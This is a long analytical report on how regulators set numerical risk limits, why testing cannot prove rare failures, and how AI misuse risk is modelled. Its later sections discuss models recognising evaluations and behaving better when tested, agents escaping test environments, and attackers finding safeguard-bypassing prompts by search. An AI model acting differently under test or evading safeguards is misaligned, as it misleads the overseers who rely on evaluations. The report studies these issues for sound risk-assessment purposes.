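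The objection is more serious for the pathogen policy of 2026 than for the Asilomar levels. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has an airlock, but not whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of producing a more dangerous virus. Reviewers have to estimate that probability to apply the rule, so the policy depends on estimates as much as a numerical limit would. But reviewers can keep their estimates private, which prevents outsiders from checking them. They could at least publish the estimates, with ranges, before anyone agrees on a limit. The same objection applies to AI developers' capability tiers when the wording is as vague.

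Tiers also give agencies less reason to collect data than numerical limits do. To apply COSPAR's limit, NASA had to ask for an estimate of growth on Mars, even a poor one, while a laboratory can meet its containment level without anyone knowing how often such laboratories have accidents. In August 2026, fifty years after the first guidelines, NIH proposed a replacement that keeps the tiers but adds a national centre to collect and analyse reports of accidents and near misses (*Request for Comment*, 2026), the kind of records Gryphon could have used in 2016.

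## How long each step took across industries

Regulators have taken from about one year to more than fourteen years to adopt a risk limit after it was proposed. Adoption came 19 to 55 years after the first published figure of the same kind. The table gives the dates for the limits in the preceding sections. A dash means the step has no clear date of its own.

| Limit | First figure | Official proposal | Adoption | Routine use | First figure to adoption | Proposal to adoption |
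|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, United States | 1967 | 1982 | 1986 | 1995 | 19 years | 4.5 years |
| Reactors, Britain | 1967 | 1988 | 1992 | — | 25 years | 4 years |
| Aircraft systems, United States | 1969 | 2022 | 2024 | 1982 | 55 years | 1.7 years |
| Cancer-causing residues in food, United States | 1961 | 1973 | 1987 | — | 26 years | 14.5 years |
| Benzene emissions, United States | — | 1988 | 1989 | — | — | about 1 year |
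| Gas-field earthquakes, Netherlands | — | 2015 | — | — | — | — |
| Automated vehicles, European Union | — | — | 2022 | — | — | — |
| Contamination of Mars | — | — | 1964 | until 1984 | — | — |

Both reactor rows start from Farmer's curve. The aircraft row starts from the Concorde standard, although the figure of one in a billion came slightly later. It ends with a rule, but that figure is still in guidance rather than in the rule itself. The 1.7 years between the FAA's proposal and its rule understates how long the work took, because a working group had given the agency a draft in 2002.

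If the FAA's 1982 circular counts as adoption, the 55 years shrink to 13, and the average for the four limits with both dates falls from 31 years to 21. The table shows that these durations are possible, but a handful of chosen cases cannot support a statistical forecast of how likely they are. The cases are also not independent, since British and American nuclear regulators drew on the same early work and American agencies copied the cancer figure from one another.

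### Four answers for American reactors

The American nuclear goals have the fullest set of dates, and the time they took depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting point | Date | Years to adoption in August 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | 1954 | 32 |
| Farmer's curve | 1967 | 19 |
| First full risk study of a power reactor | October 1975 | 11 |
| Advisory committee's letter asking for goals | May 1979 | 7 |

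For the first 13 of the 32 years, nobody had suggested a curve like Farmer's. Once there was a method of estimating risk, it took 11 years to arrive at a criterion for judging it. The last interval, 7 years, best measures how long the work took after official advisers asked for a number, but by then they already had a method and several earlier figures.

By the middle of 1981, the advisory committee, two industry bodies and the reactor company General Atomic had all proposed figures, so a shortage of numbers did not cause the delay after 1979. General Atomic also proposed a limit for property damage, in line with what insurers would cover at the time. The NRC spent most of the next five years consulting on, revising and trying out the goals.

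After the goals were adopted, the NRC still had to decide how to use them. By its account, the staff proposed a plan in January 1987, and the advisory committee judged it unsuitable in May. The commissioners backed the committee's alternative in November and asked for a revised plan, which arrived in March 1989. In June 1990, they finally told the staff to consider the goals routinely when writing regulations and to document how they had done so. Counting from the committee's letter, the process took 11 years if it ended with that order, or more than 16 if it ended with the guidelines of November 1995.

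### Studies that compared industries

Researchers have compared industries for lessons on AI before, but they mostly studied how regulation works rather than how long it takes to build. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study for the International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan reviewed nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, which they chose because, like AI, these industries can harm the public, sometimes across borders. They found that government agencies in these industries commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show their products are safe enough, and inspectors check that companies comply. AI developers, by contrast, mostly governed themselves.

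They say that several high-risk industries got risk thresholds "surprisingly late", often after a conspicuous accident. American federal dams, for example, had no safety guidelines until 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. But all four industries they chose already had well-developed systems for assessing risk, which is a sensible way to find good practice but leaves out cases such as Mars and pathogen research, where years of work ended without a usable number.

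Comparing current systems can also make them look more settled than they are. The NRC's figure for core damage, less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, is only a benchmark for its staff, and its figure for a large release, less than once in a million, still lacks a workable definition of "large". Behrens and Özcan describe both as requirements that operators must show they meet.

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to choose cases more systematically. They scored all the American federal agencies for which they could find data. The measures were counts of words in federal regulations that impose restrictions or refer to risk assessment and uncertainty, the share of each agency's staff with doctorates, and the largest fines it had imposed on big companies. The Environmental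 Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the score of the Federal Reserve in second place. The NRC and the FAA were also in the top 5 percent.

None of the study's variables measured how long an agency took to set a standard. A sixth variable, attention to unlikely disasters, would have been especially relevant to risk limits, but the researchers discarded the data because they could not get valid results. Word counts are also a crude measure. For example, the FDA ranked last for assessing uncertainty, although its rule on animal drugs depends on very uncertain estimates of cancer risk.

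Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the ranking only as a way to find cases worth studying. They deliberately looked for extreme cases, so the list is unsuitable for estimating an average. The table of durations is missing financial rules, even though several financial regulators scored very highly in the ranking.

### Fifty-eight workplace standards

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, provides a larger and less selective sample. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by Congress's auditors, covers all 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. Most of them govern equipment, training or exposure to chemicals and don't limit the chance of death, so they show how long regulation takes in general.

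The 58 OSHA standards took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months). The fastest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years. Ten took less than three years and 16 took more than ten years. Getting from a published proposal to a final rule took an average of 39 months, so more than half of the time passed before there was a proposal. The last column of the table of durations leaves out that earlier work.

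GAO measured from the date OSHA first announced publicly that it was working on a standard. By that measure the NRC was fairly quick, because it began its safety-goal project in autumn 1980 and finished in less than six years. The NRC took about 54 months to go from proposal to adoption, which was longer than OSHA took, but that included a trial period.

The sample has two biases that make OSHA look faster than it was. It includes only finished standards, so it leaves out the one on silica dust, which OSHA had been working on since 1997. The time count can also start over after a failed attempt. GAO counts about four years for benzene, from July 1983 to September 1987, but OSHA had already lost two court cases over earlier benzene standards, and it went seven years without issuing a permanent one.

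GAO's interviewees mainly blamed the procedural requirements that Congress and successive presidents had added since 1980, OSHA's repeated changes of priorities, and court review that was stricter than for most other regulations. For example, OSHA has to show that meeting a standard is technically and financially feasible for employers in each affected industry. Its staff have to visit workplaces to determine this, but they need the employer's permission to enter for this purpose. Designing a survey of an industry and getting it approved takes at least a year.

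These causes do not fully explain the pattern. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, even though the procedural requirements remained. GAO could not find the reason. OSHA also took 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard, according to *GAO Chief*, an EHS Today report on a Senate hearing about the study.

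The fastest of the 58 was an update of OSHA's permissible exposure limits, which cap workers' exposure to a substance. It is the closest example in the sample to an agency rushing through a set of numerical limits, and a court later struck it down.

### Late standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that translate its general duties into specific practices. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards, and the European Commission has to approve them.

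According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked standards bodies in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI systems within 23 months, by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish their standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the normal route, in which working groups comment on a draft, national members and others respond in a public enquiry, and a formal vote follows. Under the new measures, a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the enquiry would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait until the next edition. The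 law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Only a listed standard gives companies the presumption that they comply. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement of the first listing to 19 October 2026, 41 months after the request.

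That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems that Article 17 of the Act requires companies to have, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It is about how a company organises its work, which is an easier subject than how much risk is acceptable. The other standards were still unfinished in October. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, which include the most advanced systems.

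In a Substack post written before the first standard appeared, adamleonsmith attributed the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for an unusually large and diverse committee to agree, and a lack of established practice to write down. Only the third cause is peculiar to new technologies. The post notes that the revision of a European cement standard had gone on for more than a decade.

### Accidents, methods, borrowed numbers and deadlines

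Accidents and scares seem to prompt regulatory work more reliably than they get it finished. The Three Mile Island accident led to safety goals in about seven years, and the Huizinge earthquake led to a proposed limit in about three. But 28 years passed between the cranberry scare and the FDA rule now in force, and 24 between the Alaska Airlines crash and the FAA's new maintenance requirements. Work can also start without an accident, since Britain's tolerability figures came from a planning inquiry.

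A method of estimating risk seems close to essential for setting a limit that lasts. Aircraft engineers could measure failure rates, and their limits have lasted for half a century. COSPAR had no sound estimate of microbial growth on Mars and dropped its limit after twenty years. Even with a method, setting a limit can be slow. The FDA had Mantel and Bryan's method from 1961 but did not finish until 1987.

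The FDA also had an existing risk level to borrow, so borrowing a number does not guarantee speed either. Regulators did borrow numbers in the faster cases: the Environmental Protection Agency took about two years for benzene after a court ruling, and the European Commission took three for automated vehicles after a law called for technical rules. But both regulators also had usable data and outside pressure to act, so the table cannot separate the effect of the borrowed number from the effects of the data and the pressure.

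Of the factors that might shorten the process, deadlines have the best statistical evidence. Congress or the courts set time frames for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and these took an average of 55 months. GAO's figures imply an average of about 100 months for the other 49. Other factors may explain part of the difference. Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, and legislators may be more willing to set a deadline when a problem is already well understood.

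The standards for the EU AI Act missed two deadlines, and in 2026 legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. In most areas the rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts they moved to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. Companies will therefore have to comply by the new dates even if the remaining standards are late again.

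## What testing and experience can prove about rare failures

A deadline can make a regulator choose a risk limit sooner, but it does not help anyone show that a system meets the limit. The most direct test is to run the system many times and count the failures. The rarer the permitted failures, the more runs this takes, and the number quickly becomes impractical.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with an unknown probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run is unlikely, so statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give the clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

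(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, an analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, which is how Mantel and Bryan arrived at their figure of 460 million mice.

One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, because the analyst can then rule out only those values of p that would make one or fewer failures unlikely.

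| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

If one failure occurs in 30,000 trials, the analyst can claim only that the probability of failure is below about 1 in 6,300. Lowering that limit back to 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 17,000 more trials without a failure.

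For a yearly limit, each trial is one year of one system. Confirming the NRC's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, from experience alone would require 400 equally safe reactors to run for 75 years without an accident. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system is too risky if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. Confirming from experience that a system is below that limit would take 30 million years without such an event. Running more copies would not shorten the wait, because the limit covers the whole system with all its users. After four years without such an event, an analyst could conclude only that the yearly chance is below 53 percent.

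Instead of waiting, the developer in Buhl and colleagues' example argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event.

### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by measuring the failure rates of separate parts and multiplying them. Two papers from 1993 explain why software engineers cannot do the same.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a flight computer's software fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single computer that just met the requirement would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing ten computers at once would reduce the average wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed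 more than ten.

Testers can also fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

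Testing improves software reliability more and more slowly, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, because it tends to expose the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence that it hadn't was another long run without failures.

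Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on 1 input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

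Testing also cannot establish that two versions of a system fail independently when failure rates are very low. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but they actually do so once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might then conclude that the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

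Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a program with a clean record is to keep running without failure. For an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about a program that has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is t/(t + s). The program therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of doubling its record, and a program with 1,000 clean hours has only a 1 in 10 chance of lasting another 9,000. They applied similar reasoning to a developer's past products. If a method of writing software has succeeded n times out of n, the next attempt succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). An AI company with ten safe releases would still have a 1 in 12 chance that its next release is unsafe, assuming the new model resembles the old ones.

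Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Disagreement over whether reliability can be measured is partly about how low the target failure rate is. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety software, most strongly for the most critical systems, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

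Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems. If a system received one input a month and a tester could run one every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to check the same requirement. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once and ask them 3 million test questions. If none of the answers is harmful, the rate of harmful answers is probably below 1 in a million. But a model that answers 100 million questions a day could still give up to 100 harmful answers daily, and the test would not show how often a harmful answer leads to a disaster.

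### Hundreds of millions of miles

Driverless cars show how long it can take to gather this evidence when failures are only moderately rare. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

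By the zero-failure bound, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars' death rate were 20 percent below the human one, showing that they were safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for a fleet of a hundred cars. If the rate were only 5 percent lower, it would take 215 billion miles.

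Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost exactly RAND's minimum, but the record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and died after another car hit them, as Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports. Even if that was the only death, the 95 percent bound would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. To bring the bound down to the human rate, Waymo would need a total of about 435 million miles with no second death. At the latest quarter's pace of 50 million miles, that would take most of another year.

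RAND's benchmark also covers all kinds of vehicles and roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets. Clubic notes that Waymo has still driven too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. These are the company's own figures, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by an institute that American insurers fund, found 81 percent fewer injury crashes over an earlier 50 million miles. The institute's president warned that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

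### Why clean AI tests prove less

The bound of 3/n holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the tests resemble real use. Waymo's cars come fairly close to meeting these conditions because they drive in ordinary traffic on the same streets where they will continue to operate. General-purpose AI models are much further from meeting them.

Test questions for a model are often variations on a few themes. If a developer writes 300 questions and rephrases each a hundred times, the 30,000 answers may contain little more information than 300 would. In that case, the defensible bound is close to 1 in 100, although applying the formula to all 30,000 answers gives 1 in 10,000.

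Developers also keep changing their models, and users find new ways to get more out of them, for example by connecting them to other software. In their example, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, plus some extra training, and require a new safety case once a system has used up that allowance. Developers would rarely record more than one year without a failure before they had to start counting again.

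Tests may also contain the wrong mixture of tasks. Suppose a model fails only when asked to operate a certain kind of industrial equipment, and such requests make up 1 in a million tests but 1 in a thousand real uses. Tests would then understate the failure rate by a factor of a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot list its environments in advance.

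Rare failures are harder to rule out when people are deliberately trying to cause them, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, a random test of 3 million prompts has a 99.7 percent chance of missing all of them. An attacker who finds one by systematic search can reuse it and share it with others. The failure rate for those attackers is then close to 100 percent, and a random test that found no failures provides almost no evidence about that rate.

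Unlike aircraft parts or laboratory mice, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human raters and 50 percent for guessing. More capable models may be better at it.

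If a model both recognised tests and behaved better in them, the failure rate estimated from those tests would be too low. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. Adding more tests of the same kind does not help, since the developer usually cannot tell which ones the model recognised. Making the tests more realistic would help, but a developer can't be sure that they are realistic enough.

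### Starting from other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods combine the engineers' prior beliefs with the test results, and conservative Bayesian methods do this with as few assumptions as possible about those beliefs.

For example, an assessor may be 90 percent confident, from studying a design, that its failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The limit is 1 in 10,000. The assessor has no further opinion, so the method uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit: a 90 percent chance that the probability is exactly 1 in 100,000, and a 10 percent chance that it is just above the limit. After n clean trials, the odds that the system meets the limit are

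(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(n × (0.0001 − 0.00001)) = 9 × e^(0.00009n)

The assessor reaches 95 percent confidence after about 8,300 trials, instead of the 30,000 that the ordinary bound requires. But with an initial confidence of 50 percent, the assessor needs about 32,700 trials. The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, so someone has to justify that confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same dependence at lower failure rates. If testers have only a thousand hours to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, they essentially have to believe that it does before they begin. For a reactor, that belief can rest on physics and a long record of similar parts. AI developers have much less to base it on, because they do not yet understand in detail how their models produce their behaviour.

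### Counting near misses

Serious accidents usually follow smaller, more frequent failures, so analysts can count the smaller failures and estimate how often they turn into accidents. The invented reactor with two diesel generators would lose outside power and one generator about once in 250 years. Among a hundred such reactors, this near miss would happen every two or three years. If the generators failed independently, a complete loss of power would happen only once in 250 years among all hundred reactors.

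In a near miss, analysts can observe only the first part of the sequence of failures that could lead to an accident, and they have to fill in the rest. If a maintenance mistake sometimes disables both generators, they won't discover this by counting the times when only one failed.

Bishop (2016) proposed a similar shortcut in reply to RAND in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people when a computer is driving. He read RAND's graph as showing that about a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied on the same list that this would be true only if the cars met the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

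The old ratio of deaths to crashes may also no longer apply if the mix of crashes changes, as it did in later data from Waymo. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. This change was probably for the better, since the most serious crashes fell by more than injury crashes as a whole, but a million miles of driving would not have been enough to show that.

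AI developers can count blocked attempts at misuse, or cases in which an AI agent gets out of its test environment without doing damage. These counts can show whether safeguards are improving. To estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe from them, an analyst would also need to know what fraction of such events would lead to a catastrophe. Road-safety researchers can work out how often a crash is fatal from millions of car crashes, but no comparable record exists for AI.

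### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can release a system to a few users first and expand access as the system's operating record grows. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects of this kind for driverless cars, with developers, insurers, governments and consumers sharing the liability. They also wanted regulations to provide for collecting evidence from the pilots, reviewing it on a schedule and changing the safety requirements accordingly.

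The expected harm at each stage is at most the bound on the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses and the harm per failure. Suppose a service has had 30,000 uses without a failure, and each failure would kill one person. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so another 30,000 uses would cause at most 3 deaths on average. If they cause none, the bound halves, and the developer can make the next stage twice as large with the same maximum expected harm. Lowering the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes about seven doublings of the total number of failure-free uses.

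If an observer has no evidence except a system's record of running without failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 2 chance that the system will fail before its total operating time doubles. Staged release is acceptable for driverless taxis despite this risk because a failure usually harms a few people, and the company can take the cars off the road while it investigates.

Gradual release offers much less protection when one failure can kill thousands. An early user who got enough help to build a biological weapon could do as much damage as one among 100 million users. The developer has also often vetted the early users, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the public will behave, as Thomas's condition implies. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer cannot withdraw them after the first failure.

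## How a risk estimate for AI is built and how uncertain it is

When a developer cannot collect a long enough record of safe use, an analyst can calculate the risk from the separate stages of each scenario, as WASH-1400 did for reactors.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a risk estimate needs both a causal chain and numbers. Most published estimates cover only a model's abilities, which are just one input to the calculation.

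### The formula, with invented numbers

For deliberate misuse, the calculation for one scenario is

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

The analyst then adds up the scenarios. This is the f × c of the invented plant, with the frequency split into three parts. An attack usually takes several steps, so the chance of success is itself a product:

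chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The word "given" matters because attackers who complete the first step tend to be more skilled than average, so they are more likely to complete the second. Multiplying all attackers' average success rates for each step would therefore underestimate the risk.

The analyst does the calculation once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it. The improvement that AI gives them is called uplift. In the following example, criminal groups try to shut down hospital computers. All the inputs are invented.

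| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching the main systems | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of then shutting them down | 20% | 25% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **about $51 million** |

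No input rises by more than half, but the expected damage rises fivefold.

Uncertainty in the inputs multiplies in the same way. Suppose each of the six inputs to the estimate with AI could be half or double the stated value. If all six were wrong in the same direction, the true damage could be as low as $0.8 million a year or as high as $3.2 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel out. In that case, if each input's range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 2^√6, or 5.5, in each direction. Its 90 percent range runs from $9 million to $276 million, so the top is 30 times the bottom. If each input could be wrong by a factor of three, the top would be more than 200 times the bottom.

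This estimate would be of little use to a regulator who had set a limit of $100 million a year. The central figure is about half the limit, but there is roughly a 1 in 4 chance that the true figure is above the limit. Raising every input by an eighth would double the estimate and put it over the limit, and nobody knows the number of criminal groups that precisely. The few very high values also pull the average up to about $86 million, so the result depends on whether the analyst reports the central figure or the average.

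The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An analyst who underestimates what AI can do will probably set several inputs too low, and the true range is then closer to the extreme figures.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) carries out this calculation for nine kinds of attack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing secrets. It measures harm in dollars and divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a popular catalogue of attackers' methods.

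The researchers estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 would raise the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to give little help, so this result does not show that AI makes most cyberattacks worse.

Their published example is a gang of about ten people that breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom. The table gives the estimates for gangs that get no useful help from AI. The low and high columns are the 5th and 95th percentiles, except in the row that combines five steps, where each is the product of the five steps' figures in that column.

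| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Five further technical steps, combined | 18% | 47% | 73% |
| Victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

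At the most likely values, about 6 percent of attempts succeed technically and 2 percent end in a payment, or 38 ransoms a year. The estimate ranges from one ransom in 80 years if every input is at its low value to more than 4,000 a year if every input is at its high value. Treating the errors as independent narrows the range to very roughly 2 to 260 a year. It is still this wide even though ransomware is a common crime with police records, court cases and an industry that studies it, and it does not yet include the damage per attack or the effect of AI.

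### Where the inputs come from

A single input, such as the figure of ten gangs, can depend heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues started with an estimate of 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers, assuming that three large operations had 150 customers each and five smaller ones had 50 each. They then assumed that about a third of these groups were gangs of the right size, that 40 percent of those gangs attacked companies of the right size, and that 40 percent of that subset both stole and encrypted data. Finally, they multiplied the result by 29 percent, a survey figure for the share of attacks that begin with a software flaw. Each step is reasonable, but a critic could change any of the assumptions by half without contradicting the evidence.

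They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from how much work a gang could handle, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need to be paid to stay together. They chose 200. The estimate of 350 assumes that 10 percent of attempts succeed technically. But multiplying their own most likely values for the steps gives about 6 percent, which would raise that estimate to about 550, above the top of their range.

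The definition of an attempt matters even more. One source cited in the paper counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 per criminal. The paper's own estimate, based on past successes, is 35 per criminal. The larger figure probably includes every automated scan or email. Combining it with a success rate for serious break-ins would overestimate the risk by a factor of several thousand.

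Data on the chance that an attack succeeds are especially poor, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Data on attacks also go out of date. Victims in the United States of LockBit, once the largest ransomware service, paid an average of about $53,000 per attack between 2020 and 2023. After police disrupted the service, the average payment fell to about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025.

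Assessors have to find the risk scenarios before they can make any of these estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a framework for this, based on a method from older industries. Assessors sample a system's possible hazards, trace causes forwards and backwards, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. The record lets a second assessor find the step where the two disagree, but it can't show which of them is right.

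### Asking experts, and asking AI instead

No records exist of how a better AI system would change these inputs, so Murray and colleagues asked experts. The test tasks came from Cybench (40 exercises from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them). The experts assumed that an AI system could solve a given task and all easier ones, then estimated how many gangs there would be, how often those gangs would attack, and how likely each step would be to succeed.

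This design lets experts give estimates for levels of ability that no system has reached yet, and a developer can look up the relevant estimate when a new model reaches one of those levels.

The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and answered again. This form of expert elicitation is called a Delphi study. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such judgements from each expert. A Delphi study takes weeks or months.

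The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot go above 1 while a quantity has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems.

Some answers looked careless. One expert predicted that AI would cut an input to a third of its starting value, apparently without noticing what the starting value was. Another gave the same answer no matter how hard the task was.

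The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This tests consistency, not accuracy, since all nine could be wrong together. Nobody could check whether the experts were well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. The analysis therefore gave every expert equal weight.

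Human experts answered questions about only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. When the researchers combined all the inputs, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The choice of experts can therefore change the estimate as much as everything that HSE thought its early reactor calculation might have missed.

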